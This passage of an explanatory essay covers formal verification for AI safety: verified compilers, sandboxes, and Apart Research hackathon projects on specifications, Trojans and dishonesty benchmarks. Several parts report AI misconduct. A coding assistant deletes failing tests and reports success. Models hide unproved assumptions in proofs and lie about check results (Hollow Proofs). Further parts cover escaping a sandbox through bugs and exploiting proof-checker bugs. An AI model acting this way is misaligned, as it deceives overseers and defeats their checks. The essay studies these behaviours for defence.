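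Galois' *High Voltage* describes a current test of this approach. The project aims to verify about 1,200 lines of C code in WireGuard, a program in the Linux kernel that creates encrypted connections between computers. This code handles the handshake, in which two computers agree on secret keys. The proof would show that the code follows the protocol's specification and is memory safe, meaning that it never reads or writes memory it should not.

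Two companies are trying to do this separately. Galois uses language models with VST, an established set of tools for proving properties of C programs in the proof language Rocq. Math, Inc. is using Lean, which has less mature tools for such code. A centre at the research organisation RAND funds the work. Such a proof usually takes years of expert labour, which Galois hopes to cut to days or weeks.

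Galois has announced the plan but no results. It describes the project as "win-win" because it will produce either a verified handshake or a detailed account of what prevented the verification. The account would help researchers but would not make anyone's connection more secure. Even a successful proof would cover only a tiny part of the kernel's tens of millions of lines, and a bug elsewhere could still overwrite the memory the handshake uses.

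Tegmark's group is working on Signal, which he says will be the first formally verified messaging app. The libcrux dispute showed that calling software "formally verified" tells people little unless they also know what the proofs leave out.

### Verified compilers

A compiler translates a human-readable program into instructions for a processor. A compiler bug can turn a program proved correct into instructions that do something else. An attacker who controls the compiler can also insert a hidden weakness into every program it translates, and nobody will find it by reading those programs. A verified compiler comes with a proof that the instructions it produces always behave as the original program allows.

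Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argued for such tools in two 2026 posts, *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* and *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves the systems that produce the next, better AI. A compiler is a good place to try this safely, because its specification can stay the same while everything else about it changes.

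Suppose an AI rewrites a compiler so that the programs it produces run 10% faster. People keep the old specification and the old proof checker, and they accept the new compiler only if the AI supplies a valid proof that it meets the specification. They can then use the new compiler to speed up the AI's own software and repeat the process. After a hundred rounds, the compiler may be too complicated for anyone to understand, but it still translates programs correctly. The AI's motives don't matter, since it could only insert a hidden weakness that the specification allows.

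The proof doesn't cover anything the specification omits. Most compiler specifications, for example, don't mention how long each instruction takes, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from such timings. The method also applies only to improvements that keep a system's behaviour within a fixed specification. A faster compiler does this, but a more capable language model is supposed to behave differently from the old one, so developers can't prove that it is still safe by proving that it gives the same answers.

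### What verified software secures

Verified software is most useful for properties of the software's own behaviour. Engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, that nobody can log in without the right password, that a robot's motors never receive a command above 2.5 metres per second, or that an agent only takes actions on a permitted list. These properties hold even if a hostile and very capable AI sends the inputs, as long as the proof's assumptions about the hardware and the attacker are true.

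Verified software is well suited to building barriers around an AI. Testers often run models in a sandbox, and a model that finds a bug in the sandbox can escape. A proof could rule out escapes through bugs in the code it covers. It would not stop an agent from misusing a connection that the sandbox deliberately leaves open, such as one for downloading software.

Proving that a program does no harm elsewhere is much harder. One participant in the discussion of Dickson's post describes a program that sends ordinary requests to a database on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. Ruling this out would require a description of every other system the program might contact, including the bugs nobody has found. The alternative is to forbid all contact, which would make many programs useless.

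Verified software also does nothing about what an AI writes. If a coding assistant deletes two failing tests and tells its user that all tests pass, a verified messaging app will encrypt the report and deliver it unaltered.

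## What hackathons have contributed

A small program can check a vericoded proof, but a person still has to supply the specification and decide whether it is right. In May 2026, teams at a weekend hackathon built tools to help with that step. Apart Research, an AI safety research organisation, ran the hackathon. It has held such events since November 2022, first as Alignment Jams and later as Apart Sprints. Each event has its own topic, and earlier ones covered the testing and reliability of neural networks.

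### How an alignment jam works

An alignment jam usually begins on a Friday evening with a talk introducing the topic. Participants form teams of up to six, online or at a local site, and hand in a short report by Sunday evening. According to Apart Research's *Apart Sprints*, they get starter code and project ideas, and mentors answer questions on a chat server. Participants in the earliest jams averaged about 16 hours of work each, so a team of three put in little more than one person's working week.

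Judges then compare the reports. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 event at which a panel of more than 40 judges score each project on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. The prizes total $6,000. The organisers also check submissions for dangerous information before publishing anything.

The best teams can apply for a fellowship to continue their work. Apart Research describes it as a remote programme that lasts four to eight months, takes 10 to 30 hours a week, and turns a hackathon idea into published research.

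Apart Research has published these participation figures:

| Period | Hackathons | Participants | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 | 63 signed up, 34 submitted | 11 |
| November 2022 to mid-2023 | 13 | over 900 | 168 |
| January 2026 | 1 | over 500 | 70 |
| All events, undated | 42 | 3,000 | 485 |

About half of the people who signed up in December 2022 submitted a project. That share may not have changed much, since the totals come to about six participants per report, twice the average team size of three among the 34 people who submitted in December 2022.

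### The testing hackathon of December 2022

The invitation to the AI testing hackathon of 16–18 December 2022 suggested that teams use automated verification to test neural networks for properties such as corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction). Apart Research received eleven projects. None of the five it described when announcing the results (the four winners and an honourable mention) attempted a proof.

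A team could have proved a small part of corrigibility in a weekend. Suppose the network that sets the robot's speed had a third input s, which is 1 when somebody presses the stop button. The property would be

for every x1 and x2: if s = 1, then f(x1, x2, s) = 0

A verifier could check this within seconds for a small network. But like the earlier rule about stop commands, the formula does not cover a system that blocks the signal before it arrives. A team that wanted to verify corrigibility in full would have had to solve the specification problem first.

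In the winning project closest to verification, Clément Dumas, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Liam Imadache built a small collection of transformers with Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, and tried out detection methods on them. The network with the spike is a very simple example, triggered when x1 is near 0.3335. The team noted that most detection methods need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model often doesn't have. They offered 50 euros to the first person who could propose a way to find their trigger. The judges agreed with their conclusion that Trojan attacks are far ahead of the defences.

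Agatha Duzan, Matthieu David and Jonathan Claybrough looked for evidence inside a model instead, using Contrast-Consistent Search. This method searches the model's internal values for a pattern that assigns a statement and its opposite probabilities adding up to 1. They applied it to descriptions of everyday behaviour, some clearly right or wrong and some ambiguous. The clear examples fell into two groups, and the ambiguous ones spread out between them. The team concluded that the method generalises well to ambiguous cases. That would explain the spread, but the method might also give examples middling probabilities because it fails on unfamiliar ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require examples that are unfamiliar but not ambiguous.

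Two other winners studied how performance changes with training and model size. Alex Foote measured how a model's error on different groups of tokens changed during training. At one point the average error jumped and then recovered, but the average hid a small group of tokens whose error moved in the opposite direction. The other team tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on counting letters, chaining premises and solving equations. According to Apart Research's summary, larger models did worse on one task, and on another, results fell and then rose as size increased. A good test result therefore may not carry over to a larger model.

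The honourable mention went to "This is Fine(-tuning)", a benchmark that trains a model on wrong examples of a task and measures how quickly its performance drops. A slower drop counts as greater robustness. One reader commented that a network that always outputs 42 would get the maximum score because it cannot learn anything. The classifier that labels every image "7" posed the same problem for local robustness. The reader proposed training the model on both wrong and genuine examples and comparing how much it learns from each, though a model might not be able to beat the baseline on such a test until someone finds a way to filter out wrong examples.

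This exchange took place in public soon after the event and improved on the benchmark's definition in two paragraphs. The same reader also noticed that the online code for the project on ambiguous examples appeared to be missing, which would prevent anyone from repeating that experiment.

### The reliability hackathon of May 2023

The Machine Learning Reliability and Verifiability hackathon took place on 26–28 May 2023. In its announcement, *Hackathon : Machine Learning Reliability and Verification*, one local host, AISIG, invited groups of one to six students to compete with teams around the world for 2,000 euros in prizes. Apart Research gave the opening talk.

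The announcement begins with the problem that neural networks in safety-critical uses have to cope with situations unlike their training data. It calls for research towards "validating the safety of neural networks" and suggests benchmarks and interpretability tools as methods. Despite its title, it does not mention proofs. Most of what it describes is informal verification, which suits a weekend event for students better than proofs do because anyone who can run a model can test it.

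### The secure program synthesis hackathon of May 2026

Three years later, formal methods had become the main subject. Apart Research ran the Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon on 22–24 May 2026 with Atlas Computing, an organisation that develops tools for writing specifications. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2025) had announced a grant to build prototypes of such tools, beginning with plain-language descriptions of cryptography.

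Secure program synthesis is vericoding that also automates writing the specification of what it would mean for the program to be secure. *How to solve secure program synthesis*, an essay from before the event, argues that the specification is the hard part because AI can already write programs easily and is getting good at proofs. It is fairly clear that a trading system must process every transaction exactly once, within a certain time, but much less clear what a note-taking app should do.

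The essay also warns against promises of a library of safety properties reusable for any program, because a property refers to the behaviour of a particular program. This seems too strong as a general rule, since memory safety makes sense for any C program. But a memory-safe note-taking app can still delete the user's notes, so somebody has to write down what that app must never do.

*The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon* (2026), the announcement by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists four tracks:

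- Specification elicitation: tools that extract exact specifications from ambiguous sources such as documents and old code.
- Specification validation: ways to check that a proposed specification captures the intended behaviour.
- Vericoding and related workflows, in which a specification is the starting point for generating and ranking programs.
- Attacks on proof tools, for example by feeding unusual inputs to the small program that checks proofs.

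Apart Research's *Impactful AI safety research* summarises nine projects dated 25 May 2026, the day after the event. Several of them try to infer a specification that nobody wrote down, each starting from quite different evidence.

Chorus looks at how other programs use a function. Python's groupby function groups equal items in a list only if they are next to each other, so callers usually sort the list first. From 30 calls to groupby, Chorus recovered this sorting requirement, which the function's built-in description leaves out. The result is neat, but it covers a single function whose behaviour experienced programmers already know.

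CwicSpec instead runs a function written in C on many inputs and looks for rules that fit the outputs. The team reports that the prototype rules out too few useless candidates to search effectively. Both approaches can only recover what programs already do or what programmers already assume, so a mistake that everyone has made becomes part of the specification.

Another team addressed this by comparing different interpretations of an unclear request. One part of their system proposes specifications, another looks for cases where they differ, and a stand-in for the user decides which behaviour is right. On held-out programming tasks, the resulting programs passed 96.2% of hidden tests, up from 73.3%. The team chose tasks whose requests lacked important details, so the improvement on ordinary requests is probably smaller. A real user may also be less certain or less consistent than the stand-in.

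Another project changes the program to find gaps in the specification. Suppose the speed limiter contains the line "if v ≤ 2.5 then v else 2.5", and its specification requires only that the result never exceed 2.5 and that speeds within the limit stay unchanged. If we change the last number to 0, the robot stops whenever the network outputs 3 metres per second, but Dafny still accepts the program. The changed program, known as a mutant, shows that the specification is missing a condition.

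Some surviving mutants reveal no gap. For example, changing "≤" to "<" in the same line makes no difference, because both versions return 2.5 when v is 2.5. The team used a constraint solver to discard such mutants and a language model to suggest improvements to the specification based on the rest.

### Checking a safety specification that an AI wrote

*Counterexample-Guided Validation & Repair of LLM-Generated Safety Specifications* reports the most detailed numbers on specifications. A language model turns a written policy on access to sensitive biological material and data into exact rules, and the team's program checks whether the rules match the policy.

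Suppose the policy grants access to people who have clearance, up-to-date training and an approval that has not expired. The model's version doesn't check the expiry date. An engineer tests it with four requests, one that meets every condition and three that lack clearance, training or approval. The faulty version handles all four correctly.

The team's program applies four kinds of check, each of which could catch this mistake:

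1. It breaks the policy into separate obligations and looks for a rule that covers each one. Here it finds no rule about expiry.
2. It generates many requests and compares the decisions with the intended ones.
3. It changes one detail of a request and checks that the decision changes as it should. If somebody has access, the same request with an expired approval must fail.
4. It asks the constraint solver Z3 for a request on which the written rules and the intended policy disagree.

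The third check compares two runs, as a monotonicity check does for a network. It requires only a statement of how one detail should matter, not a complete version of the correct policy.

The team tested this on 30 simulated specifications of the kind a language model might write, and on 60 more with deliberately added faults. Small manual test suites caught 63.3% of the faults, and the systematic checks caught 98.9%. For the most serious faults, the figures were 55.3% and 100%. The overall percentages are consistent with 90 faulty specifications, of which the manual tests caught 57 and the systematic checks 89.

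The size of this gap depends on how small the manual suites were. In the example above, a fifth request with an expired approval would have caught the mistake. The team also designed the faults and the checks, so the faults may be the kinds that the checks detect. A language model can make other mistakes, such as misreading "approval by the safety officer or the director" as requiring both. If the same misreading entered the list of obligations, the first check would confirm it.

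A more basic difficulty is that the second and fourth checks need an exact version of the intended policy for comparison. The team could supply one for an experiment, but anyone who already has one doesn't need a language model to write the specification. In practice, users would have to rely more on the checks that compare two requests and on the list of obligations, which a person would have to review.

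The program can also return its counterexamples to the model so the model can correct its rules. This fixed 29 of the 30 simulated specifications and raised their average score from 70.1 to 95.4. The team reports that one repair made something worse. They also ran the whole process once with specifications from a real model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. When they gave the model the list of obligations, its rules covered all of them, but a rule can cover an obligation and still be wrong.

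A full research project has used a similar method. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* describes VeriSpecGen, which divides a plain-language description into separate requirements, writes tests for each, and uses failed tests to find the clause that needs repair. With Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded on 86.6% of the tasks in an existing benchmark. That figure is how often a real model ended up with an acceptable specification, whereas the weekend project's 98.9% is the share of planted faults that its checks noticed, so the two figures don't show which system is better. VeriSpecGen's result is stronger evidence that the general method works. The weekend project adds an example of applying it to a safety policy, where some mistakes are far more serious than others.

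### Proofs with a hidden gap

A model that writes proofs can also misreport whether they work. *VeriBench launch* gives an example of a Lean file containing a program that adds two numbers, two tests that pass, and two theorems about the program with the word "sorry" in place of each proof. Lean accepts such theorems without proof, much as F* accepted the admitted modules in libcrux, so the file compiles. A model can do the same in Verus by writing "assume".

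*Hollow Proofs: Measuring LLM Dishonesty with a Formal Verifier* uses this feature to test for lying. Such tests are difficult because a false statement may be an honest mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore first asks a model what it believes, then checks whether its statements under pressure are consistent with that belief. *Hollow Proofs* objects that this kind of test cannot independently check the belief it starts from. Verus can check a belief about a proof, because it determines whether the proof works and has a special mode that detects unproved assumptions.

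The team looks for two kinds of dishonesty. In a hollow proof, the model hides an unproved assumption and denies having used one. In a grounded lie, the model correctly judges that a proof failed but claims under pressure that it succeeded.

The team asks the model "did your last check pass?" rather than "is your proof complete?" because a model that wrongly answers "yes" to the second question may simply be overconfident. The first question concerns a result the model has already received, so the team argues that a wrong answer can only be a lie. That is slightly too strong, since a model that has run 20 checks may confuse the last one with an earlier one. The benchmark partly allows for this by giving no verdict of dishonesty when the model's stated belief is too unreliable.

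In a pilot, DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Flash both reported their results honestly under deadline pressure, although both had shown that they knew how to cheat. Even if a model had attempted each of the benchmark's 121 tasks once and never lied, the rule of three would only put its rate of lying on similar tasks below about 2.5%. A model might also be honest here because it expects someone to rerun the verifier, but lie about claims that nobody can check.

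The project's main value is its definition. Nobody has an exact specification for deception in general, but a machine can evaluate "the model never reports a failed check as passed". The team also treats one kind of true but misleading statement as dishonest, which is reporting that a hollow proof passed the ordinary check. This case resembles the coding assistant's report about the deleted tests. The method works because a verifier supplies the right answer, so it would not extend to advice about medicine or politics.

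### Whether a second model helps

*Does Oracle Quality Matter?* examines how to help a model whose proof has failed. The usual method is to return the verifier's error message and let the model try again. The team used a second model, which they call an oracle, to analyze each failure and add comments, such as an input for which the program goes wrong.

One hackathon project used 50 Dafny tasks from *A benchmark for vericoding*. When the oracle was Claude Sonnet, which was as capable as the model writing the proofs, the final success rate did not change. The share of tasks solved within two attempts rose from 66% to 72%, or three more tasks. Among the 42 tasks solved both with and without the oracle, the model was faster with the oracle on nine and slower on six.

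These differences are too small to show that the oracle helped. If it had no effect, each of the 15 tasks whose speed changed would be equally likely to get faster or slower, and nine or more would get faster about 30% of the time.

The team then used a stronger model, Claude Opus, as the oracle. This solved one task that had failed in every earlier condition. Sonnet's feedback had only been that the proof ran out of time, but Opus's feedback identified a lemma, or smaller result, that the proof needed and did not use. The team concludes that the quality of the oracle matters more than having one.

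This may be right, and the missing lemma is a believable explanation. But the conclusion rests on a single task, and the experiment cannot distinguish the benefit of Opus's advice from the benefit of using a more capable model. If Opus could have written the proof itself, a developer might as well give it the whole task. A better comparison would also let Opus work alone, on many of the harder tasks, with the same total compute. The model already solved at least 42 of the 50 tasks without any oracle, which leaves little room to see an improvement.

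### What continued after the weekend

Hackathons have led some participants to careers in AI research. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI* names Sami Jawhar, who joined METR largely because of a hackathon project, and Cameron Tice, who founded the research organisation Geodesic Research. Foote, who studied error during training in December 2022, later wrote two papers on interpretability through the fellowship, according to Apart Research's *From Idea to Impact*. Philip Quirke, who had worked in IT and had no experience of AI, became a research lead at the company Martian in less than two years.

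All these accounts come from publicity by Apart Research, which has no reason to include people who attended and then did something else. Esben Kran, its chief executive, acknowledged in 2023 that the organisation did not have the capacity to track everybody's career. In surveys, participants said they were roughly nine or ten percentage points more likely to work on AI safety after attending. These answers are hard to interpret because people give them right after an exciting weekend and may change their minds.

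Apart Research reports 22 publications and 485 hackathon reports. Even if each publication came from a different hackathon report, fewer than 5% of the reports would have led to one.

Apart Research lists two papers directly relevant to verification, *Understanding addition in transformers* (2023) and *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024). A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task. The list does not link either paper to a specific hackathon, so they are weak evidence about what people can produce in a weekend hackathon.

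Addition is nevertheless a good subject for this kind of research, because tests can easily miss its hardest cases. When a person adds 999,999 and 1 on paper, a carry passes through every column. For two random numbers of six digits, with zeros allowed in front, this happens only if the last digits add up to at least 10 (a 45% chance) and the digits in each of the other five columns add up to exactly 9 (a 10% chance each). The probability is therefore

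0.45 × 0.1^5 = 0.0000045

or about one in 220,000. A network that gets only these sums wrong would pass nearly any random test. Researchers who understand how its circuit handles carries know to test these cases directly, and somebody who has verified an addition circuit once may be able to reuse it in a larger network.

### How much weight the results can bear

Renan Araujo, who donated to Apart Research's 2023 funding appeal, had organised a hackathon with about 30 participants. He valued the events for finding talented people but was less sure about the quality of the research. He suggested that it might be a mistake to concentrate on publishing it, and wanted somebody with more technical experience to assess the projects.

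Kran replied that anyone can read the projects and that judges had generally been pleasantly surprised by their quality, given the time available. He also argued that academic publication is an underrated way to develop research, because it imposes deadlines and brings outside review. However, a project can be impressive for two days' work and still provide little evidence for its conclusion. Peer review addresses Araujo's doubt for the few projects that undergo it, but the doubt still applies to the reports that teams submit on Sunday evening.

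The 2026 projects have predictable weaknesses. One conclusion rests on a single task, another rests on two versions of the same model, and the most impressive percentages concern faults that the team itself had created. Apart Research's summaries mention no independent replication. If 70 teams each run a small experiment, some will get striking results by luck, and judges who reward novelty and impact are more likely to choose those.

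The hackathons are cheap, however. In 2023 Apart Research asked for $50,000 to run five of them, including prizes and a project manager's salary. Its events had averaged 13 projects each, so each project would cost about $770, not counting participants' unpaid time or the organisation's other staff. At that price, the events can be a good investment even if most projects fail.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues defend the format differently, arguing that many independent attempts at the same problem show which parts are tractable and where a field has blind spots. The May 2026 projects support this to some extent, since teams looked for missing specifications in how callers use a function, its outputs, the differences between possible readings, and altered programs. A single research group would probably have pursued only one of these ideas.

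New ideas are also useful for informal verification, because tests usually miss situations their designers didn't think of. Apart Research reports that a hackathon with METR attracted over 100 participants, who proposed 230 new evaluations and built 28. Someone still has to check whether those evaluations measure what they are supposed to, as the criticism of "This is Fine(-tuning)" showed.

Some results, such as counterexamples and machine-checked proofs, hold regardless of who produced them or how long they took. *Hollow Proofs* comes with its tasks and the program that runs them, so other researchers can repeat the pilot on more models. But the claim that the quality of an oracle matters more than having one at all needs a larger experiment before anyone should rely on it.

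By this standard, the track on attacking proof tools was particularly promising. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* criticises the common assumption that formal work is automatically free of sloppiness. An AI under pressure to deliver a proof might exploit a bug in the checker instead of finding a real proof. A single false theorem that the checker accepts would demonstrate such a bug. None of the nine projects in Apart Research's list attacks a checker directly.

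The May event also led to a four-month fellowship, planned for June to October 2026, with mentors including Mike Dodds of Galois. *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* says small teams will work on specification, validation and resistance to attack. Four months would give a team time to try the checks for safety specifications on faults that real models make, in policies someone else wrote.
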